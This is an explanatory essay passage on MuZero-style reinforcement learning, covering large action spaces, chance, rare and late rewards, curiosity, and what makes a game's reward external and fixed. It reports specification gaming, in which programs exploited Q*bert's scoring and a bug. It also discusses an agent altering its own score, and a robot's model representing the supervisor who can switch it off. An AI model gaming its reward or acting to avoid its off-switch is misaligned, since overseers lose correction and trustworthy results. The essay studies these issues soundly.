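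$$\hat{\pi}(a) \propto \frac{\hat{\beta}(a)}{\beta(a)}\,\pi(a)$$

where $\beta(a)$ is the probability of drawing action $a$ and $\hat{\beta}(a)$ is its share of the actions drawn. If the search draws directly from the policy, $\beta$ and $\pi$ cancel out. Twenty different samples then get a prior of 5% each, and the policy's influence comes entirely from which actions are in the sample.

In Go, 50 samples per position came close to the strength of a search over all 362 moves. In Ms. Pac-Man, three of the 18 actions were nearly enough, but two were not. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated human body with 21 action dimensions from pixels alone. With a more detailed body of 56 dimensions, it beat earlier published results with less than a tenth of the practice. (The results for Go, Ms. Pac-Man and the 56-dimension body come from single training runs.)

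So a short list of actions isn't essential. The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on a benchmark of simulated bodies with typical real-world problems added, such as delays, noise and missing observations. They gave the network a memory to help with missing observations. Each task has three levels of difficulty and a maximum score of 1,000.

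| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 861 | 517 | 245 |
| Two-legged walker | 960 | 449 | 71 |
| Four-legged robot | 987 | 946 | 348 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 109 | 1 |

Sampled MuZero significantly outperformed the other programs at the easy and medium levels. Hubert and colleagues say it also did so at the hard level, but there it was slightly behind the best of the other programs on two of the four tasks. All the programs did badly at the hard level, so the complications seem to be hard for reinforcement learning in general. The benchmark also varies the bodies themselves, for example the length of the pole, over a wider range at the harder levels.

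### Chance and hidden information

MuZero's model predicts a single next situation for each action, which can mislead the search when chance is involved. Suppose someone tosses a coin, and the player looks at it and then bets on heads or tails. A correct bet wins a point and a wrong one loses a point. A player who can see the coin always wins, so the situation before the toss is worth 1. MuZero's model has to represent both results of the toss by one hidden state. If it has learned from random bets, it predicts an average of 0 for heads and 0 for tails:

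$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1),\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1)\right) = 0$$

Stochastic MuZero's search has a separate branch for each result of the toss. It can choose the best bet in each branch and then take the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(1,-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(-1,1) = 1$$

The program receives no list of the possible chance outcomes. During training, an additional network takes what happened next as input and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code in advance. Schrittwieser (2022) reports in the blog post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* that the program ended up using 21 codes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

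Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as MuZero did. In backgammon, it used a much smaller search to beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per move. It also easily beat MuZero at 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. Schrittwieser says it did better at 2048 than programs that had the game's simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts its average at about 510,000 points and calls this comparable to other learning programs. On either account, the program learned to play a game of chance well without a simulator.

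Hidden information, which the original MuZero left aside, is more difficult. Schrittwieser suggests in his post that hidden cards may look like chance to the program, and that Stochastic MuZero can therefore handle them. But the games he reports on, Go, 2048 and backgammon, have no hidden information. A poker opponent is also less predictable than dice, whose odds never change. The meaning of a large bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and a good opponent will adjust this to the way the program plays. Poker programs that reached superhuman play used other methods.

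Chess can look like a game of chance to a program that treats its opponent as part of the environment, because the same move can have many different results. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) tested a program related to MuZero on chess set up this way, and it significantly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from recordings. MuZero's success at ordinary chess relies partly on its search choosing the moves for both sides.

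### Minecraft and robots

In Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and make tools. Each world is different, players see only what is in front of them, and finding a diamond takes a long series of steps. The game therefore tests several parts of the objection at once.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a planned series of easier tasks. Like MuZero, it learns a model that predicts rewards, but it also trains the model to reconstruct what the player sees. Starting from situations stored from earlier play, it uses the model to predict 16 steps ahead and trains its policy and value estimates on the results. Unlike MuZero, it follows its policy without searching when it plays. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than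 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, and outperformed programs designed for particular kinds of task. It still learned Minecraft by playing it for 100 million steps.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings, without playing the game. The task requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video, only a small part of which has to be labeled with the player's actions. It then learns from recordings labeled with tasks and rewards to imitate the players and predict the rewards. Finally, it practises inside its own model, with a penalty for straying too far from the behavior it imitated. The penalty makes sense because the program can't try out new behavior in the real game. Obtaining a diamond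 for the first time is a weaker achievement than obtaining one reliably.

Dreamer 4 learns most of its model before it receives any task or reward, so it is less likely to leave out something that a later reward depends on, like the lamp in the earlier example. It can use one model for several tasks, and the current task cannot directly influence what the model predicts. Oh sees this separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do in it as an important step toward more general intelligence.

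Hafner and colleagues chose to learn from recordings with robots in mind, because letting a half-trained robot practise is often unsafe. They rank DreamerV3 among the best learning programs for robotics as well as games, but say its model works for narrow environments and can't capture the complexity of the real world. Video models trained on more varied footage, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, still struggle with the precise physics of objects, they say. This is close to Chelsea Finn's complaint in 2018 that robot simulations miss the details of touching a surface, a problem that learning the simulator from data hasn't yet solved.

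### Should these results persuade a sceptic?

The defenders' best argument is that researchers relaxed each condition on which critics said the successes depended: perfect models, vast amounts of practice, short lists of actions and the absence of chance. They did this within about three years of MuZero, mostly with modest changes to the same algorithm. EfficientZero, for example, used one 50,000th as many frames as the original Atari runs. If the conditions had been essential to the approach, relaxing them should have been much harder.

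A sceptic can answer that researchers have mostly tackled these difficulties one at a time. EfficientZero needed little practice, but it had the real emulator. MuZero Unplugged didn't need the emulator, but it had 200 million frames of another agent's practice. Stochastic MuZero handled dice, but it could see the whole board. A real robot faces all of these difficulties together, and when Hubert and colleagues combined several of them in simulation, the humanoid's score fell from 289 to 1. Dreamer 4 is the best reply so far, because it dealt with long tasks, a limited view and a lack of practice at the same time. But it did so in a computer game, whose rules stayed the same between the recordings and the test.

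### A world with nothing outside the game

None of these programs had to deal with an open world. A Go program can only place stones or pass, its only input is the board, and nothing else affects who wins. Even Minecraft, which people call an open-world game, is closed in this sense, because only the game and the player's actions determine whether the player gets diamonds.

Critics usually treat the closed rules of games as a reason to doubt that success in games will carry over to other tasks. In an online discussion of whether reinforcement learning is dangerous, one participant instead found them reassuring. He argued that although MuZero can find superhuman ways to play, the structure of the game and of its model guides its search, so we can be confident that it won't become a general superintelligence with ambitions of its own. Another participant replied that this confidence wouldn't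 extend to a program that could learn an open-ended model of any aspect of the world, including itself.

The first participant answered that a program can't reach a rare and distant reward without a lot of guidance, whether from the environment, extra rewards or some future technique. The more guidance it has, the more easily people can predict roughly where it will end up. The second agreed about the extremes but thought that a program could have enough guidance to work well and still find solutions its designers never imagined. For example, nobody can tell from MuZero's code which chess strategies it will discover, only that they will probably help it win.

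By the end, the two disagreed less than it first seemed. The first participant accepted that improved versions of MuZero in more general environments could do surprising things and would be more worrying. He still thought it reasonable to say that the original MuZero, playing its original games, would not merely pretend to pursue the goal its designers had set. So for both of them, the reassurance depends on the game as well as the algorithm.

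Training pushes MuZero's model to include whatever helps predict rewards, values and good actions. In Go, all of this is on the board. For a warehouse robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers, it would include the people who walk in front of the robot, the state of its battery and the supervisor who can switch it off. A good enough model would have to represent these, and a search using that model would compare actions partly by their effects on the people, the battery and the supervisor.

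## What happens when the reward is rare, late or missing?

The history of DeepMind's programs suggests an argument that nothing can replace the reward. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and MuZero planned without being given the rules, and the programs were still at least as strong as before. But every program in the series received the results of its games.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody tried removing the reward from any program in the series. By the same argument, plentiful practice would be irreplaceable, since all the programs had that too. Yet EfficientZero later played well after only two hours of practice per game. To find out whether reward is different, we need to look at cases where it is scarce or absent.

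### MuZero with no reward at all

The following description of what MuZero would learn if it never received a reward is derived from its loss, not from experiments.

Suppose that an Atari game returns 0 after every action. Predicting a reward of 0 is then always correct. The value target adds up ten rewards and the value $\nu$ that the search found ten steps later, so it becomes

$$z_t = 0 + \dots + 0 + \gamma^{10}\,\nu_{t+10}$$

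If the network predicts a value of 0 everywhere, the search finds 0, the target is 0, and there is no error to correct. If the network starts with other values, they shrink toward 0. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.97, so once the predicted rewards have reached 0, a hundred rounds of training on these targets would leave about 5% of the original values.

The search then finds no action better than another. The pUCT score depends only on the priors and visit counts, and if the 18 joystick actions have equal priors, 50 passes visit each of them two or three times. The policy therefore learns to keep giving them similar probabilities. Since the correct reward, value and policy are now the same in every situation, the dynamics function $g$ could return the same hidden state whatever was on the screen, and the loss would not penalize it. *On the role of planning in model-based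 deep reinforcement learning* (2020) and *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) point out that MuZero's training does not directly constrain the hidden states.

A real network's values would never be exactly equal, and the search rescales even tiny differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. MuZero might therefore pick up arbitrary habits, but nothing would steer them toward good play.

Board games are different because MuZero is given a list of legal moves. Without results, every game looks like a draw and every position is worth 0, but the search never visits an illegal move at the root, so the policy still has to learn which moves are legal. In the opening position of chess, spreading probability evenly over all 4,672 encoded moves gives the policy a cross-entropy of 8.45, compared with 3.00 for spreading it evenly over the 20 legal moves. Training requires these predictions up to five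 moves ahead, so the hidden state would have to keep track of the pieces, including captures. MuZero would learn a good part of the rules but play legal moves more or less at random, because it would have no reason to prefer winning to losing.

### Six games MuZero played badly

Every Atari game gives some reward, but a few give almost none. MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games, and the results Schrittwieser and colleagues list for those six suggest that the way a game gives out points was a major reason.

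| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 | rare |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | rare |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 | rare |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 | rare |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 | late |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 | late |

In the first four games, according to Badia and colleagues, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to get past timed traps and moving enemies and collect keys to open doors in the right order. Random play earns nothing there, so MuZero's early games would have been much like games with no reward at all. In Pitfall, a random player loses points on average. MuZero's score of 0 suggests that it learned to avoid losing points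 but never found a way to gain them.

Starting MuZero further into the game didn't help much. When Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from positions that human experts had reached, it averaged 57 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 21 in Venture, compared with 25 and 18 for random play from such positions. In Pitfall it averaged −801, worse than random play's −349.

Rare reward can't fully explain MuZero's poor result in Venture, because R2D2 received the same rewards and beat the human tester there. The late rewards in Skiing and Solaris pose a different problem, since the player in Skiing is sure to receive a reward eventually.

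### Late rewards

In Skiing, the player has to ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. Badia and colleagues explain that the only reward comes at the end and is proportional to the time taken, so the program has to learn that missing an early gate made the final result worse.

MuZero's discount adds a stranger difficulty. Suppose that a run takes $T$ steps and costs a penalty proportional to $T$ when it ends. From the start of the run, the discounted penalty is proportional to

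$$T \times 0.997^{T}$$

This number grows until $T$ is about 333 steps, or 22 seconds, and shrinks after that. The discounted penalty, in seconds, is $40 \times 0.997^{600} \approx 6.6$ for a 40-second run and $300 \times 0.997^{4500} \approx 0.0004$ for a five-minute run. An agent that maximized its discounted reward would therefore ski as slowly as the game allowed. MuZero and R2D2 used the same discount and ended with almost the same score, far below random play. They may well have learned to delay the finish, which the game's makers did not intend.

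With a discount of 0.9999, the discounted penalties for the same two runs are 38 and 191, so the faster run is better. When Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 this discount, its average score in Skiing rose to −4,596. They write that it surpassed the human tester, but their table of averages puts the tester slightly higher, at −4,337. They couldn't use the higher discount in every game because it made learning unstable in others.

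R2D2 did much better at Solaris when it was trained to use a longer memory. Its network carries information from one step to the next, and Badia and colleagues raised the number of steps over which they trained it to do so from 80 to 160. This version scored 52,501, more than four times the human tester's score. MuZero has no such memory and sees only the last 32 screens, so the same change would not apply to it directly.

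### Rare rewards

Weak exploration is the most obvious possible explanation for the results in the other four games. MuZero tries new actions only through random noise and random choices, and neither leads it toward places it hasn't been.

Two earlier programs did better without any bonus for novelty. R2D2 and a similar program, Ape-X, each scored over 1,800 points in Venture and over 2,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. Ape-X practised for 22.8 billion frames per game, not much more than MuZero's 20 billion, so the amount of practice probably doesn't explain the difference. The way the programs spread their randomness may explain it. Ape-X introduced a formula that makes each copy of the program act at random at a different rate. Agent57 later adopted the formula, with rates from 40% of actions down to about one in 3,800. Some copies therefore keep to a plan long enough to make progress, while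 others try unlikely actions. All of MuZero's copies follow the same rule. Nobody reports having tried the Ape-X scheme on MuZero, so this explanation is a guess.

Planning does little to help MuZero find a first reward. Its search relies on a model that learned to predict rewards from past play. If no copy of the agent has ever picked up the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the model hasn't been trained to predict points for doing so. Jinke He and colleagues found that the model is poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies, and a policy that reaches the key would be very unfamiliar. The search also makes only 50 passes, too few to reach a reward hundreds of actions away.

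Agent57 dealt with rare rewards by adding a reward of its own for novelty. Its total reward is

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

Here $r^e$ is the change in the score, $r^i$ is the novelty bonus and $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus. The bonus combines two measures of novelty. The first compares the present screen with a memory of the current game and fades within that game, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. The second fades slowly over training, as the agent becomes familiar with a place across many games.

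The program learns 32 policies, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3 and discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999. The bonus helps the program find points, but a separate procedure chooses which policy to play in each game and bases that choice only on the score.

Badia and colleagues also tested programs with only the novelty bonus or only the adjustable discount, which comes close to a controlled test of the rival explanations.

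| Game | Human tester | Adjustable discount only | Novelty bonus only | Both (Agent57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 11,540 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 0 | 15,195 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 63,953 | 79,716 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 2,259 | 3,249 | 2,624 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 67,306 | 44,771 | 44,200 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −3,851 | −19,818 | −4,203 |

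The discount was necessary in Skiing, where the bonus alone didn't help, and the bonus was necessary in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Private Eye required both, although the bonus alone came close, and either one was enough in Venture and Solaris. The averages come from only three to six training runs and vary a lot, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 15,195 in Pitfall. None of these programs plans with a model, so the experiment doesn't prove that the same additions would fix MuZero's failures.

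A bonus for novelty can also lower the score. Badia and colleagues illustrate this with a room of 15 × 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Touching the coin earns a point and ends the game. Walking straight to the coin maximizes points, but an agent rewarded mostly for novelty should visit all the other squares first. In the Atari game Surround, where trapping the opponent also restarts play, an earlier program with a novelty bonus did no better than random play. Agent57 largely solved the problem by using separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty.

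### Going back to promising places

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that exploring programs often lose track of promising places, or fail to get back to them because they keep trying random actions on the way. Their program, Go-Explore, therefore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping screens that look alike when shrunk to a coarse picture. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the emulator to that moment, and takes random actions from there. It adds any new kind of situation to the archive. If it finds a better route to a known situation, for example with a higher score, it replaces the old route.

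The result is a list of actions that works only if nothing unexpected happens. In a second phase, the program trains a policy to match or improve on its best routes while the emulator randomly repeats some actions. The trained policies beat the human tester in all six of MuZero's weak games. They scored 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 in Pitfall, where the margin was narrower.

When the researchers let the archive distinguish situations by room, position, level and keys, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. This version used some human knowledge of the game but had no human play to copy.

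Go-Explore also solved a task in which a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for placing an object on the right shelf. A standard learning program found no reward in a billion frames. A program with a novelty bonus earned intrinsic rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and its trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

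Practical tasks often have rewards like this. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. Rewarding it for getting closer would provide more feedback, but could lead it into a dead end near the machine.

The score still matters in both phases of Go-Explore, because it helps decide which routes to keep and what the final policy learns. The method makes up for rare rewards partly by relying more on the simulator. AlphaZero's search could return to any position, and Go-Explore gets a similar power from the emulator. (Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version in which a trained policy, instead of the emulator, takes the program back.)

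### Playing without the score

The programs so far still had the score to aim at. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, took it away. They trained agents on 48 Atari games and several other environments using only curiosity, which they defined as the error in predicting what happens next:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action, $\phi$ a network that turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, and $f$ a model that predicts that list for the next screen. The training signal comes from the observations, because the agent earns a high reward when the model's prediction is far off. As the model improves, familiar events earn less reward and the agent has to look elsewhere.

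The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents, because it can reveal much of the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a program that earns a point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score without ever seeing the game's score. In the curiosity experiments, dying sent the agent back to the start of the game. The agents generally learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and so earned them little curiosity reward.

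Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the games when $\phi$ had learned to pick out what the agent controls, and in 70% when $\phi$ was an untrained random network. (A figure caption gives 71% and 67% for most of the training.) Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the agents scored nearly as high as programs that had trained on the score. In a separate test on Super Mario Bros., a curious agent reached 11 different levels.

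Burda and colleagues offer an explanation that limits what one can conclude from this success. Designers build games to lead players to new things, and they tend to put points along the way. In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, so an agent looking for surprises collects points without seeking them. Where points and surprises don't coincide, curiosity can do worse than random play, as it did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

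In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximizing bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies went on so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colors.

This two-player experiment is the closest the study comes to self-play in a board game. Two curious chess players might behave similarly. Each would have a reason to steer toward unfamiliar positions, but checkmate would only return them to the opening, which they would have seen millions of times. They might become very good at reaching strange positions without learning to play chess well.

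Reward gives MuZero's network something to learn from and determines which outcomes count as success. Curiosity can replace reward as a learning signal, but it can define success only where someone has already arranged for new outcomes to also be good ones.

Curiosity can slow learning when part of the environment is random, as Burda and colleagues showed by putting a television in a virtual maze. The agent could change the channel, which brought up a random picture. No model could predict the next picture, so changing channels never stopped being surprising. The agent was also rewarded for reaching a goal in the maze, but it learned to do this much more slowly with the television there, though it sometimes succeeded in the end. In the same maze without the television, agents with both curiosity and the reward usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents with only the reward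 never found it.

### More recent programs

Later curious programs have scored much better. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports that a program reached 5,147 points in Montezuma's Revenge without receiving the score during training. The human tester scored 4,753, and MuZero, which did receive the score, got 0. An older method of the kind Burda and colleagues used scored 2.68. The 5,147 is the highest average the program reached during training, so the researchers needed the score to find its best moment. The study's stated reason for using the score is that earning many points requires visiting many parts of the game, which is again a result of how somebody designed it.

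The result also depended on a predictable emulator. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) repeated the experiment with an emulator that sometimes repeats the previous action at random, and the same program almost immediately stopped finding new rooms. A modified version, designed to handle unpredictable outcomes, explored most of the rooms with or without this randomness.

Much of this research now treats curiosity as preparation for learning a task. The program in *APS* (2021) first explored Atari games without reward and then trained on the score. Its median human-normalised score was three times that of DQN, which had learned from the score for 10 million steps. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) trains a policy to spread its time evenly over the situations it can reach, then uses that policy as a starting point for tasks with rare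 rewards. So far this has worked in simple navigation tasks, and the paper presents the work as a first step. Both methods reduce the amount of reward a program needs to learn a task but don't eliminate it.

"Reward-free" is also a slightly misleading name. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that curiosity methods still define progress by an engineered signal, such as prediction error or novelty. Animals are curious without an engineer, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly observes that nature defines no reward function for living things and that evolution must have given them some preferences of their own. But evolution kept the preferences that helped animals survive and reproduce, and a program that rewards itself for surprise has been through no such selection, unless one counts researchers discarding versions that explore poorly.

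Exploring without a task may still be a good way to learn a model. MuZero's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect its current reward, such as the lamp in the earlier example. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) let agents explore without a task, then tested how useful their models were for controlling simulated bodies, handling objects and playing open-ended games. In visual tasks that combined familiar elements in new ways, the best models came from agents that sought novelty both within an episode and over their whole lifetime, as Agent57 does. Such an agent would have had a reason to flip the switch in the room with the lamp, at least until the light stopped being new. It would still have to learn, from somebody or from the environment, that keeping the lamp on now earned a point.

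## What makes a game's reward external and fixed, and which other tasks have one?

The reward in Go has four convenient properties, which are easy to overlook because chess and shogi share them:

- It comes from outside the learner, and it is not somebody's opinion of how well the learner did.
- The environment computes it in the same way throughout training.
- No action available to the learner changes how the environment computes it.
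- A higher reward is what the designers want.

A reward with the first three properties is externally fixed, but it can still lack the fourth and reward the wrong thing.

### Winning at Go

When a game of Go ends, the environment counts the points each side controls and determines the winner. The count depends only on the board and the rules. The scoring method stays the same throughout training, although winning gets harder as the opponent improves. MuZero can place a stone or pass, and neither action changes how the environment counts. MuZero receives a reward of +1 for winning, which is what its designers wanted it to do.

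They did not ask for big wins. Suppose that a safe move wins 99% of the time, by half a point, and an ambitious move wins 90% of the time, by 20 points. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the two moves are worth

$$0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$$

so the program should play safe. If the reward were the margin, and every loss were by 10 points, the safe move would be worth about 0.4 points and the ambitious one 17. A program trained only to win can therefore give away points when it is ahead, which may look careless to someone who admires a crushing victory.

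### Predicting a reward and deciding what to reward

MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, but the game determines what they are. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the targets for these predictions as "simply the observed rewards", so when a prediction is wrong, training adjusts the model and leaves the game's rewards unchanged. Even a program that predicted every reward perfectly could not change what earns points.

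Reinforcement learning methods rely on the user to define the reward function, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. This was easy for DeepMind's researchers in Go, because players had agreed on what counts as winning long before anyone wrote a program to play it.

### High scores without good play

An Atari score is also external and fixed. The game's own code computes it, and that code stays the same during training and can't be changed by joystick inputs. But the highest score doesn't always come from the kind of play the game's makers intended.

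Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained programs on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method that uses neither search nor value estimates. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a policy network and played a game with each. They then ranked the copies by final score alone and combined the top 50 into the starting network for the next round.

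In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms to complete levels, this method found two odd ways to score. Instead of finishing the level, one program waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The program lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the trick.

The other program found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick failed in 22 of 30 test games, but the average score was still 263,242 points, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the other two training runs.

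Milder versions appeared in other games. In Alien, a program picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appear, to collect the points for killing them. (It did not notice when the invincibility ran out.)

It seems more accurate to say that the Q\*bert program exploited the scoring than that it altered it. The game's code went on awarding points as written, and the game's programmers had not foreseen this sequence of jumps. The distinction matters more for an agent that can run commands on the computer that scores it, because such an agent may be able to change the score directly.

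### A reward for compressing video

Few practical tasks come with a score. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind and Google made one for VP9, a compression format that popular video services use.

For each frame of a video, the VP9 encoder needs a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how much detail to throw away. A low number gives a better picture but uses more bits. The aim is the best possible quality for the whole video without exceeding a target bitrate. This requires planning because, if a video begins with a person talking and ends with sports highlights, bits spent on the first half are not available for the second.

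MuZero fits this task quite well. Its action is the number for the next frame, and its observations are statistics about the video and the results for the frames already encoded. The encoder can also measure how well it did. Quality here means the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original and the compressed video. Halving that error adds about 3 decibels.

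The encoder returns two numbers, quality and bitrate, but MuZero needs one. A common solution is to subtract a penalty for every bit over the target. Mandhane and colleagues tried this, but no single penalty suited all videos and targets, and the resulting program did not compress well or stay within the target.

They therefore made MuZero compete with its own past results. For each combination of video and target, the system keeps a moving average of the quality $\bar{P}$ and of the overshoot $\bar{O}$, which is the bitrate minus the target. A new attempt with quality $P$ and overshoot $O$ earns

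$$
\text{reward} =
\begin{cases}
\text{sgn}(P - \bar{P}) & \text{if neither } O \text{ nor } \bar{O} \text{ is above } 0 \\
\text{sgn}\big(\max(\bar{O},0) - \max(O,0)\big) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Suppose that past attempts at a video averaged 38 decibels and stayed within the target. An attempt at 38.2 decibels that also stays within it earns +1. An attempt at 40 decibels that goes over earns −1. If past attempts averaged 20 kilobits per second too many, a new one that is only 10 over earns +1, whatever its quality. MuZero thus learns to respect the limit first and to improve the picture second.

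Mandhane and colleagues tested the trained policy, without search, on 3,062 five-second clips from a public YouTube dataset rather than on YouTube's live traffic. At equal quality, it used 4.72% fewer bits on average than the encoder's standard method. A second version, whose reward also gave some credit for unused bits, saved 6.28%. The first version exceeded the target in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method.

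The savings were smaller by other measures of quality. On VMAF, which aims to reflect what viewers perceive, the two versions saved 0.53% and 1.88%. The reward was based on PSNR, which is calculated from the average squared difference between pixels, and viewers may not care much about that difference.

The reward also changes during training, unlike the result of a Go game. An encoding that earns +1 early on can earn −1 later, because the average has risen. The agent's own actions move that average, so in principle it could encode a video badly now to make the next attempt more likely to earn +1. MuZero had no incentive to do this, since each result counted only toward the decisions made in that attempt.

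The original MuZero also faced a rising standard, because its opponent kept improving, but Go provided the opponent and the rule for deciding who won. For video, people had to choose the measure of quality, the comparison with past results and the order of priorities. They also had the network predict several measurements of the encoding, and found these predictions crucial for learning the dynamics, apparently because a single +1 or −1 per video was not enough.

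### Games that state neither rules nor goals

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, might seem to have no given reward. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The instructions tell an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

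According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the model receives the state of the game and its progress through the levels along with each grid. Nobody tells it in advance what completes a level, but it finds out when it has completed one, much as MuZero did with checkmate.

This feedback is rare. Beyond the easy opening level, random play should solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries, so a program that started like MuZero, with random moves, would have little to learn from. There is also little time to learn. The official test stops a model after five times as many actions as a typical person needs for the level. A model that finishes a level earns credit according to

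$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

so taking 100 actions where a person needed 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and controls what information it retains between turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations.

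| Model | Conditions | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at release in March 2026 | official test | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Much press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much retained reasoning and condensed conversations helped Sol. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

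By either score, Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and goals quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is stronger evidence against the closed-rules objection than MuZero's results, because MuZero needed a huge amount of practice for each game.

The goal of each game was in the code before Astra played, and the code determined when a level was complete. If Astra guessed the goal wrongly, the next level did not open. Astra's result is therefore not evidence that a program can do without an external reward. ARC Prize notes that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

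The benchmark's designers also worried that high scores might not reflect the ability to adapt to something new, which they want to measure. To demonstrate this, they released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves. Official scores therefore come from hidden games, and the scoring formula limits the credit for finishing a level in surprisingly few actions, in case a model finds a shortcut like the one in Q\*bert.

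| | From outside the learner and its raters | Same throughout training | Beyond the agent's reach | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the margin doesn't matter |
| Atari | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| VP9 compression | only partly: past results set the standard | no, the standard rises | not entirely, since past results move the standard | mostly |
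| ARC-AGI-3 | yes | yes | yes | yes, on games the model hasn't seen |

Outside games, the closest equivalents are tasks where a computer can check the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field that provides exact feedback on correctness, as long as the underlying model knows enough about the field. It adds that building the checkers is expensive, citing the environments for training coding agents. Exact checks can also miss errors, as when software tests pass a program that fails only in cases nobody thought to test.

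### Is one reward enough?

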